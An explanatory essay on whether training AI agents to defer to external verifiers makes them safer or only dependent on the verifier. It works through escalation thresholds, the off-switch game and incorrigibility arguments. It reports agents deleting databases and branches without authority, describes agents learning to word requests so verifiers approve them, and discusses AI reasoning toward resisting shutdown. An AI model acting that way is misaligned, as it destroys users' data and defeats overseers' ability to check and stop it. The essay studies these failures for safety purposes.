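# Training AI Models to Defer to an External Verifier: Safer Behaviour or Dependence on the Verifier

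## What it means for a model to defer to a verifier

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Developers increasingly train agents to stop when they are unsure and refer the decision to a verifier, which is any source outside the model that gives a verdict on a proposed action or answer. The verifier may be a person, a program that runs checks, or a second model. Developers do this to prevent harmful actions. Critics reply that the training may only teach a model to depend on the verifier, so that it behaves safely only while the verifier is present, right and hard to fool.

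Suppose a company tells a coding agent to "clean up" a customer database with forty tables. Thirty-four are plainly in use. The other six have had no new entries for a year, but one has a name that suggests it is used for the annual tax return. A table that a program reads only in January would look unused for the rest of the year. Deleting all six would complete the task, but if any of them is still needed, its records would be lost, perhaps permanently.

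Agents have made this kind of mistake in practice. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A worse case followed at PocketOS, a small software company. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire production database and its backups on April 24, 2026, with a single call to the cloud provider. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, reports that the agent had found the access token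 for that call in an unrelated file.

### Asking, handing over and stopping

The agent that is unsure whether to delete six tables can consult, defer, escalate or abstain. It consults if it asks the database administrator whether anyone still reads the tax table, then weighs the answer along with everything else it has found. It defers if it submits the deletion for approval and lets the verifier's verdict replace its own judgement. It escalates if it leaves the tables alone and hands the whole problem to the administrator. It abstains if it declines to delete the tables without passing the decision to anyone.

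These behaviours overlap in practice. An agent that escalates and then carries out whatever instruction comes back has also deferred. But the differences matter when the verifier is wrong, because an agent that only consults it can still reject a bad answer, while one that defers will follow it. Abstaining needs no verifier, so an agent can still abstain when nobody replies, but the job is left undone.

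Researchers use these terms differently. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both an explicit refusal and a request for clarification as abstention, but not silently halting partway through a task. It also describes agents that cancel a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Asking for clarification can prevent such a mistake only if the agent asks before taking the irreversible step. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a system that answers single questions chooses once between answering and declining, while an agent can hand over in the middle of a task, when the progress it has already made affects what it should do.

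"Verifier" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. In reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for outputs that score well, the verifier scores the outputs. It may consist of executable tests, parsers, rule checks or formal proofs (*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, 2026). A deployed agent's verifier checks its actions instead. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), for instance, a program inspects each action before execution and either admits or refuses it. A mistake by this kind of verifier affects one action, but a mistake by a training verifier changes what the model learns and therefore affects every later task.

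The same program can serve as the verifier in both training and deployment. A developer could place an approval check in the training environment, penalise every action it blocks, and then ship the agent with the same check attached. The agent would learn which actions the check allows. Most of the dispute about dependence is over whether it would also learn which actions are harmful.

The verifier doesn't have to be a person during deployment either. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the user who clicks "approve" with an automated check as the default approver in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans.

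### How unsure is unsure enough

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs an escalation threshold, a level of confidence below which it escalates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one from a comparison of costs. Let c_l be the cost of escalating, which is the labour of the person who takes the question. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action, which is larger, and let a right action cost nothing. If the model is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Escalating costs c_l whatever happens. The agent should therefore escalate when

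c_l < (1 − p)c_w, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 75%, and if it is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98%. Losing a tax table might easily be a thousand times as bad as taking five minutes of an administrator's time, in which case the agent should ask unless it is 99.9% sure.

This analysis assumes that the agent knows the true value of p, but it has only an estimate. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. For example, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points and applies the 75% rule will act alone whenever its true chance is above 60%. When its true chance is 65%, the expected loss from acting alone is 1.4 times the loss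 from asking. In experiments, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also find large differences in how well models place the threshold.

In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's set-up, the human's own preference defines the right answer, so the human cannot be wrong. Real approvers, however, make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test in which neither the human testers nor the automated check caught every dangerous command. The rule therefore needs a term for the verifier's mistakes. What follows extends DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's result and is not part of their paper.

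Let the verifier give a wrong verdict at rate e, regardless of p, and let a wrong verdict cost as much as a wrong action by the model. Escalating now costs c_l + e·c_w. The agent should escalate when this is less than (1 − p)c_w, and dividing both sides by c_w gives

p < 1 − c_l/c_w − e.

With the cost ratio still at four and e at 0.1, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. Asking is therefore not always the cautious choice, since an agent that is 70% sure should ask a perfect administrator but does better to act alone if the administrator is wrong one time in ten.

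The weak point of this derivation is the assumption that e does not depend on p. Questions that are hard for the model are probably hard for the administrator too, and an uncertain agent gains nothing from an adviser with the same blind spots. Suppose the administrator errs on 10% of questions overall but on 30% of those where the model is 60% sure. The threshold for those questions is 45%, so the agent should keep them, even though it would be inclined to send them. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty. It treats uncertainty as a joint property of the agent and its support, and it sets a threshold on the probability that support would make the agent's output materially better.

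The derivation also assumes a verifier that decides the question afresh. Many verifiers only pass or block what the agent proposes, and their mistakes do less damage, because a harmful action gets through only if the agent proposes it and the verifier passes it. Passing a wrong answer or a harmful action is called a false accept. Suppose a verifier passes one bad action in ten, never blocks a good one, and causes no further cost when it blocks a bad one. Escalating then costs c_l + 0.1(1 − p)c_w. At the same cost ratio, the threshold is about 72%, close to the 75% for a verifier that never errs. The same 10% error rate can therefore justify quite different amounts of escalation, depending on whether the verifier decides the question itself or only passes or blocks the agent's proposal.

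Verifiers can also be used in sequence. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a check that scores each answer using few resources, followed by a more resource-intensive one, such as human inspection, which it treats as always correct. If the first check's score is calibrated, the best policy is to reject answers that score below a lower threshold, accept those above an upper one, and send the rest to the second check. Calibration alone does not make the first check useful, though, because a check that gave every answer the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude Code uses a rougher sequence, in which an automated check blocks individual actions and the program turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

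These rules come from classification with a reject option, which began with Chow in 1970. A classifier with this option declines to answer when its confidence is below 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining relative to the penalty for an error. Learning to defer, which *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces to a 2018 framework, passes the declined case to an expert who may also be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. This is the extended threshold above with the penalty for asking set to zero.

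### Safer and more dependent at once

The threshold determines when an agent should ask the verifier. To judge whether training an agent to ask makes it safer, it helps to measure two harm rates separately. Let h1 be the share of tasks in which the agent does harm while the verifier is working, and h0 the share without the verifier. The agent becomes safer if h1 falls, and more dependent if the gap between h0 and h1 grows. Both can happen in the same model, so people who disagree about the training can each cite a correct measurement.

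The following numbers are invented. Before training, the agent ignores the verifier, so its harm rate is the same with it and without it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate with the verifier working (h1) | 10% | 1% |
| Harm rate without it (h0) | 10% | 20% |
| Gap | 0 points | 19 points |

If the verifier works on a share a of the tasks, the trained agent does harm at a rate of 1% × a + 20% × (1 − a). This is below the old rate of 10% only if a is greater than 10/19, or about 53%. If the verifier works on 95% of tasks, the rate falls to just under 2%. If it works on only half of them, the rate is 10.5%, slightly worse than without the training.

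The gap can grow without any damage to the agent. If h0 in the example stays at 10% and everything else is unchanged, the gap still widens from 0 to 9 points, but the training is now worthwhile however rarely the verifier works, because the agent on its own is no worse than before. The damage comes from a rise in h0, which would mean that the agent has lost some caution or skill. The gap alone does not show whether h0 has risen, and an experiment can detect a rise only if it switches the verifier off.

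The share a is the fraction of risky decisions that the verifier covers, and uptime is a poor guide to it. A verifier might run 95% of the time but be down for the overnight jobs in which the agent does most of its deleting. If it covered only 40% of the decisions that could do harm, the harm rate of the trained agent in the example would be 12.4%.

h0 also depends on what the surrounding software does when no answer comes. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, there is no person to ask after repeated refusals, so Anthropic has the program terminate the process. This keeps harm low but leaves the work unfinished. Software that treated a missing answer as permission would raise h0 even if the model stayed the same.

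### Absent, wrong or gameable

The verifier can fail by being absent, wrong or gameable. It is absent when the administrator is on leave, when the checking service times out, or when the company drops the approval step to save money. It is wrong when the administrator has forgotten about the tax return and approves the deletion. This can be worse than absence, because an agent that defers will delete a table it might have left alone if it had nobody to ask.

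A gameable verifier is one whose verdict the agent can influence without making the action any safer. If the agent describes the tax table as leftover test data, a busy administrator will probably approve. The agent can learn to do this without any intent to deceive, because if training rewards approvals, any wording that wins them earns reward, whether or not it is accurate. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for training or grading without doing what it was meant to measure. Anthropic designed its automated check to guard against this. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but the developers remove the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to win approval.

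*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* makes similar distinctions for verifiers used in training. It considers separately whether a check runs reliably, whether its acceptance conditions capture the intended task, and whether an agent might edit the tests or replace the checking code. It also distinguishes a valid negative verdict from a check that failed to run. Agents need the same distinction during deployment, because an agent that treats a timeout as a rejection gives up on harmless tasks, and one that treats it as a pass acts without verification.

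The three failures affect different terms in the calculation. Absence lowers a, so more of the agent's decisions carry the harm rate h0. Honest error raises e, which raises h1 and lowers the confidence above which asking stops being worthwhile. Gaming violates the escalation rule's assumption that e is a fixed property of the verifier. When the agent can influence the verdict, e depends partly on the agent's behaviour, so an error rate that a developer measured before training may be far too low afterwards.

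## The case that deferring makes a model safer

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls this the core of the problem of controlling intelligent machines. Even without a survival instinct, a robot that fetches coffee could disable its off switch if it worked out that it cannot bring coffee when it is off. A rule against disabling the switch would not be enough, since a capable robot could obey the rule and still keep people from reaching the switch, for example by surrounding it with a moat.

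Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes to remove a machine's motive to resist being stopped. Its only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and it should start out unsure what those preferences are. If a person then tries to stop it, the machine has evidence that it was about to do something the person did not want, so stopping serves its objective better than continuing.

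People who think that deferring adds safety argue that an agent that lets a person decide is using the best evidence it has about what it ought to do, and that its caution is part of how it makes decisions.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues expressed the idea as a theorem. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a machine's objective so that it would accept shutdown, but at best this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the machine to have a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

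Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's payoff. It moves first, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human's payoffs are as follows.

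| Robot's move | Human switches it off | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

To wait is to defer, because the human's verdict decides what happens.

The proof that waiting never loses is short. A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore pays U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be,

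max(U, 0) ≥ U and max(U, 0) ≥ 0.

Both inequalities still hold after averaging over the robot's beliefs:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the expected value of waiting, and the right-hand sides are the values of acting at once and of switching off. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either.

Waiting is strictly better than acting at once or switching off if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Let G be the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, E[max(U, 0)], and let L be the expected loss from cases where it is bad, E[max(−U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth G. Waiting therefore gains G over switching off and L over acting, where L is the expected harm that the human prevents.

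### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with a robot assistant, Robbie, that can book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie does not know how much Harriet will like the hotel at that price, so it treats every net value to her from −40 to +60 as equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0.

Robbie can also explain the plan and let Harriet decide. There is a 40% chance that the hotel has negative value for her, in which case she refuses and the result is 0. There is a 60% chance that she approves, and the value then lies between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. Deferring is therefore worth

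0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Deferring to Harriet is worth 8 more on average than booking the hotel at once, because she refuses the hotel when it is bad. It is bad 40% of the time, and booking a bad one would do her an average harm of 20.

The gain from deferring shrinks as Robbie becomes more confident, but does not vanish. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shifts the range to −10 to +90, so that Robbie is 90% sure Harriet will like the hotel. Booking now has an expected value of 40, and deferring has one of 40.5.

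Russell also takes into account the loss to Harriet from spending time on a question. In the original example, Robbie should ask unless that loss is more than 8. In Neth's version, it should ask only if the loss is below 0.5. Russell regards this as correct behaviour, and says that if Harriet is grumpy about interruptions, she should not be surprised when Robbie occasionally does things she dislikes.

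### When the human gives the wrong answer

So far Harriet has always given the right answer. Neth adds a probability e that her verdict is the reverse of what she really prefers, perhaps because Robbie mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. With Russell's numbers, good hotels contribute 18 to the value of deferring if Harriet approves them all, but she now approves only a share 1 − e. Bad hotels would cost 8 if she approved them all, and she approves a share e. Deferring is worth

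18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e.

If Harriet is wrong one time in ten, the expected value of deferring is 15.4, still well above the 10 from booking at once. Deferring remains the better choice until her error rate, e, reaches 8/26, or about 31%.

In general, deferring beats acting when e is less than L/(G + L). For the Robbie that is 90% sure, L is 0.5 and G is 40.5, so e must be below 1.2%, the figure Neth reports. An agent with good reason to be unsure can benefit from a fairly unreliable adviser, but a confident agent needs one that is almost never wrong. Neth treats this as an objection to the game, because the robot's confidence may be misplaced.

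Most of the loss from Harriet's mistakes is missed benefit. Of the 26e, 18e comes from good hotels she turns down and 8e from bad ones she approves. If Robbie books without asking, she ends up in a bad hotel 40% of the time. If it asks and she errs 31% of the time, that falls to about 12%, even though the two policies have the same expected value.

If an agent proposes the same actions it would have taken alone, a verifier that can only pass or block them cannot raise the harm rate above that of the agent acting alone, however often it errs. This supports deferring as a safety measure, but the condition fails if the agent proposes riskier actions because it expects the verifier to catch the bad ones.

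A constant error rate may also be too pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. This human lets the robot act with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. Suppose β is 10 in the hotel example. Harriet then gives the wrong verdict 27% of the time when the hotel is worth 10 to her, but less than 2% of the time when it is worth −40. She errs on about 14% of all hotels, and deferring is worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes without regard to the stakes, it would be worth about 14.4.

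This does not mean that a robot should defer to everyone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could not recognise a fault in its driving.

The robot therefore needs a realistic model of human error. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that someone who lost a chess game had wanted to lose.

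### Where the gain comes from

The benefit of deferring depends on how much the human knows and how uncertain the robot is. If Harriet decided by tossing a coin, her verdict would carry no information about the hotel, and deferring would be worth 5, half the value of booking at once. If Robbie instead knew that the hotel was worth exactly 10 to her, he would gain nothing by asking her if she were always right, and would lose 0.1 on average if she were wrong 1% of the time.

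Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that contains both conditions. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

σ² × s − |μ| × q.

Here s measures how strongly the human's chance of approving rises with the true value of the action, and q is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. The first term can exceed the second only if the robot is unsure of the action's value and the human's decisions tend to match what is good for the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

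The human can also have the advantage of knowing something about the world that the model doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the human's preferences perfectly could still choose a disastrous action if it lacked a fact the human knew. The database administrator has this advantage, since the agent knows that the company wants to keep the tables it needs, but not which tables those are.

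The theorem is closely related to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 proof that, under standard assumptions, free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neth points out that Good's result covers consulting, and that deferring is a stronger commitment. If Robbie only consults Harriet, hearing her verdict but remaining free to ignore it, Robbie does as well as by deferring when e is below 31% and as well as by booking at once when e is above 31%. Deferring works as well as consulting only while the verifier is reliable enough that the agent would have followed its advice anyway.

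In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more possible actions. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise lists calibrated uncertainty and informative human decisions as the conditions of the result.

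Russell agrees that an agent that defers because it is uncertain would stop deferring once it had learned enough. He considers this harmless if the agent has learned the truth, because a person would never want to stop a robot that always did what she would have done. The danger is a robot that has ruled out her real preferences from the start. Suppose the robot is certain that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when the true figure is 12. As it observes her, it will become ever more certain that the value is 25 cents, and it will stop asking while it is still wrong. Russell's remedy is to give every possible preference some probability, however small, including preferences the designer never thought to list. In 2019 he knew of no working system that did so.

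### From the game to trained agents

A language model has no explicit distribution over its user's preferences, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, and developers have to produce the behaviour through training. *The Oversight Game* (2025) offers one way to connect the theorem to training. Its agent chooses at each of many steps whether to act alone or ask for oversight. The off-switch game is the special case with a single step and a human who can only approve or stop the action. The agent learns when to ask, and its reason to ask comes from rewards it has learned. *The Veto Variable* describes a similar idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may converge on a model that remains willing to accept correction.

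The first practical argument for training a model to defer is that it can prevent mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that nobody needs a tax table, and that deleting the table is worth 1 if the agent is right and −1,000 if it is wrong. On average, deleting the table without asking is worth about −9, leaving it alone is worth 0, and asking an administrator who is always right is worth 0.99, because the agent then deletes the table only if nobody needs it. But if the administrator gave the wrong verdict more than about 9% of the time, leaving the table alone would be better than asking, because wrongly approving the deletion of a needed table loses 1,000.

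Irreversible actions also seem to be rare, so an agent that asked before each one would seldom have to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action separately, so the estimate does not account for harmless-looking steps that might together cause harm.

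In a 2026 post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic distinguishes gaps in a plan that an agent can fill through research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. The request to "clean up old branches" raised a question of intent, since only the user knew which branches it covered.

Data from Claude Code suggest that many pauses concern the user's wishes. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that 35% of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval before acting. Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), so they often had information that the agent lacked, as the game requires.

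Pausing also usually does less harm than an accident. A user may need a few seconds to say which branches to delete, while restoring them could take hours, if it is possible at all. But Anthropic acknowledges that pausing too often has drawbacks.

### How Anthropic trains Claude to pause

Anthropic says it constructs ambiguous scenarios to train Claude and reinforces pausing over making assumptions. It also reports training Claude on a written constitution, which favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

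The constitution's wording covers consulting and abstaining as well as deferring. If training strengthens all three, the model should have something safe to do even when nobody answers.

As evidence of the effect, Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This fits the theory, since a model is likely to be less certain on a complex task. But the comparison does not include a version of Claude without the training, so it cannot show how much of the pattern the training produced. Anthropic adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

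Anthropic presents the training as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. A permission system catches only the kinds of action somebody thought to restrict. A model that recognises its own uncertainty could also stop before an action no rule covers.

### What experiments should find

If deferring works as it does in the game, an agent that can ask a well-informed verifier should do less harm than the same agent acting alone. The improvement should be largest where the agent is unsure and the verifier knows something the agent does not. A verifier with no extra information should bring almost no improvement. The agent should ask more often when its confidence is low or the damage would be permanent. When it cannot complete a task honestly, it should report the problem, if it has a channel for doing so, instead of faking a result.

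Switching the verifier off is a harder test. Without Harriet to ask, Robbie can only book or do nothing. It books, and she gets a bad hotel 40% of the time, which is no worse than if Robbie had never been able to ask. An agent that cannot reach the database administrator leaves the tax table alone. Training that produces this behaviour should therefore not raise h0, the harm rate without the verifier, and might lower it.

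An agent that can see a verifier's errors should stop deferring if the verifier is often wrong. In the hotel example, Robbie should stop deferring once Harriet errs more than 31% of the time, or at a lower error rate if Robbie is more confident. The reasoning in the game does not explain why an agent would keep following a verifier that is no better than a coin toss.

The agent should also have no reason to mislead the verifier. If Robbie described every hotel so attractively that Harriet always said yes, asking her would be worth 10, the same as booking without asking, and Robbie would lose the 8 that her refusals add. This holds only if Robbie's objective is Harriet's actual benefit rather than her approval.

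## The case that deferring only moves safety into the verifier

When Robbie proposes a bad hotel and Harriet refuses it, Harriet prevents the harm, because Robbie was ready to book. Critics of deference expect the same pattern in trained agents. Teaching a model to ask the verifier lowers h1, the harm rate while the verifier is working, because the verifier catches harmful actions. The model itself may be no safer than before.

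Critics give three reasons to expect that deferring only moves safety into the verifier. An agent has less reason to ask the verifier as it grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. The proof that deferring is worthwhile rests on assumptions that probably don't hold for real agents. And if the verifier catches every mistake, the agent may have little reason to learn to avoid making them.

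### Confident enough to stop asking

Suppose Robbie has watched Harriet pick expensive hotels on a dozen business trips, without noticing that her employer paid. Robbie first put the value of the next hotel to her between −40 and 60, but now puts it between 0 and 60, so it expects booking to be worth 30 on average. Harriet gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and Robbie thinks the only mistake she can make is to turn down a good hotel. It therefore expects asking her to be worth only 27, and books without asking. But this trip is a holiday that she pays for herself, and the hotel is worth −20 to her. If Robbie had asked, she would have refused nine times out of ten, and the average loss would have been 2 instead of 20.

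Robbie stops asking well before it is certain. If the low end of its range rises until the range is −20 to 60, asking and booking are both worth 20. At that point Robbie still estimates a 25% chance that the hotel is bad.

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it thinks it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the argument with an AI that considers three possible goals equally likely to be the right one. No outcome scores well on all three. The AI starts to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be right. If it can score at most 50 out of 100 on average without knowing which, and the programmers would score 60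 by pursuing what they want without it, it should let them switch it off.

But the AI could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. If that would score 90, shutdown is no longer the best choice. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Hiding the right goal from the AI does not remove that reason. If the AI believes that nothing people do reveals the goal, it has no reason to think they would serve the goal better if it shut down. If it believes that their behaviour does reveal the goal, it can learn the goal by watching them.

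Uncertainty alone therefore does not make an agent cautious. As the forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out, an agent that expects to learn nothing more takes the action that is best on average across the possibilities, even if many remain. The off-switch game leaves this problem out because it ends after one decision and the human's verdict is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

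*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to many rounds. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, and corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown.) In a 100-round game with two possible actions, if the robot shuts down when the human rejects one action, it loses the chance to learn about the other. So it ignores the shutdown order, does nothing for a round, and then proposes the other action. The robot has no reason to disobey if the human can reply "wait" as well as "shut off", and even without that option it does not carry out the rejected action. Most of the robots in the post that break the strict definition of corrigibility pause or fall back on cautious behaviour, which is much milder than what MIRI fears.

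The argument matters even for a coding agent that doesn't resist shutdown, if the agent is sure enough to make a deletion without asking after an administrator has approved the previous fifty.

### Does a well-informed agent need to defer?

Russell sees no harm in an agent that stops asking once it has learned the truth. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* describes such a system as "aligned but not corrigible". It would prevent people from shutting it down, but it would do what they wanted.

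The dispute is then about whether an agent can become confident while it is still wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this point. Russell objects that Yudkowsky's argument needs an AI that is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He thinks an AI pursuing a goal 0.1% different from the true one would still deliver at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than people could achieve unaided. He adds that an AI that wanted to keep observing would still have a reason to ask permission, unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless.

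Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when further evidence no longer seems worth gathering, which can happen well before the AI is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people now know how to write down to converge on values far from human ones.

A defender of Russell's approach can reply that the fault lies in the prior, the probabilities the agent starts with. If the prior includes the true goal and the agent learns well, it is probably right to refuse to shut down. But people want an off switch largely in case they got the prior wrong. In Yudkowsky's view, a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, but if the designers left out one line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

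Russell's reply works for an agent that has learned the truth, but a developer usually cannot tell whether it has. Robbie stops asking questions whether it has learned Harriet's tastes or misread her business trips, and the difference shows only in the hotels it books. The fact that an agent asks fewer questions is therefore poor evidence that it has become safe to leave alone.

### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

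The proof in the off-switch game also assumes an ideal reasoner and a human whose verdicts are always right. Neth removes these assumptions one at a time.

The first is that the robot maximises expected value. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but such an agent can refuse free information, because it also gives extra weight to the risk of being misled. To take an invented case, suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 30 or −100 to Harriet, and her verdict is right 90% of the time. If Robbie defers, it books a good hotel 45% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, which is worth 8.5 on average. A more cautious Robbie might start from the worst outcome, −100, and multiply each improvement by the square of its probability. Deferring is then worth

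−100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.45² × 30 ≈ −3.7.

This is less than the 0 from doing nothing, so the cautious Robbie does not ask. Harriet misses some good hotels but suffers no harm. Deference fails in this case, but it does not make Robbie more dangerous.

Neth then drops the assumption that the robot is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly when it gets new evidence. If the robot thinks there is any chance that it won't, it does better in some situations to refuse free information. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will have to approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably know that it can make mistakes in doing so.

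Finally, Neth allows the human's verdict to mislead the robot, as in the example where a Robbie that is 90% sure stops asking once Harriet errs more than 1.2% of the time. Making Harriet more reliable raises the confidence at which Robbie stops asking, but a sufficiently confident Robbie still won't ask. If she errs only once in a thousand verdicts, a Robbie that is 97% sure she will like the hotel (a range of −3 to 97) still books it without asking.

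Neth doubts that it would work to build a robot that assumes people never send misleading signals, because many tasks require an accurate model of human psychology. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that if a person mistakenly approved a plan with hidden harms, such a robot would conclude that the person wanted the harms.

Neth's larger objection is that if verdicts can be wrong, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and a good prior is presumably just as hard to specify as human preferences. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify those preferences correctly. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. In Neth's version, a robot that is confident enough in the plan carries it out without asking anyone.

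These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but they don't establish how often a real agent would fail to defer. Neth thinks the probability of failure is substantial because people often send misleading signals about what they want, but he gives no estimate.

### A sign error in the objective

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that assigns equal probability to two types of person. A risky action is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, while a safe action is worth 1 to both. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake introduces a sign error into the robot's objective, which then scores the risky action at 2 for the first type and 54 for the second. The robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because its objective scores that action higher than the safe one for both types.

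A faulty robot is paired with a person of the second type 5% of the time, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average result. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever she does. An off switch that the robot can choose whether to obey does not help, because the faulty robot expects no benefit from obeying it.

Carey next makes the robot unable to disobey the switch. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound robot scores 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But the loss of 2.5 returns if the faulty robot can find a way around the switch.

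Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, robots that work properly also shut down and do no useful work. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned is enough only if avoiding the switch has some downside for the robot. If the robot gains even slightly from avoiding the switch, perhaps by reusing its parts, it will avoid it.

The earlier theorem does not apply here because it requires the robot's beliefs about human preferences to be correct given the evidence. Russell proposes giving every possible preference some probability. Carey objects that no system can reason over all possible worlds and values, so designers will have to use approximations, each of which must be free of serious mistakes.

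A robot could also test its own model of the human. As Carey describes it, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot obey for a set number of steps while checking how well it predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying permanently if it predicts them badly. Carey points out that a robot with a faulty model of its own actions can pass this test. For example, a coding agent that treated archiving a table and deleting it as the same action would predict every order to archive, and then delete the tables once it was working alone.

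Milli and colleagues prove that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. They also find that the inferring robot performs worse when its model of the person is wrong, and suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

Carey's remedy is to put the protection outside the agent's reasoning. A small module, simple enough for people to verify, would override the agent when someone orders a shutdown, and the agent would have no incentive to remove it. This deliberately moves safety out of the model, which makes sense if the module is more reliable than the agent, as long as nobody treats the agent as safe without the module.

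### When the agent knows more than the human

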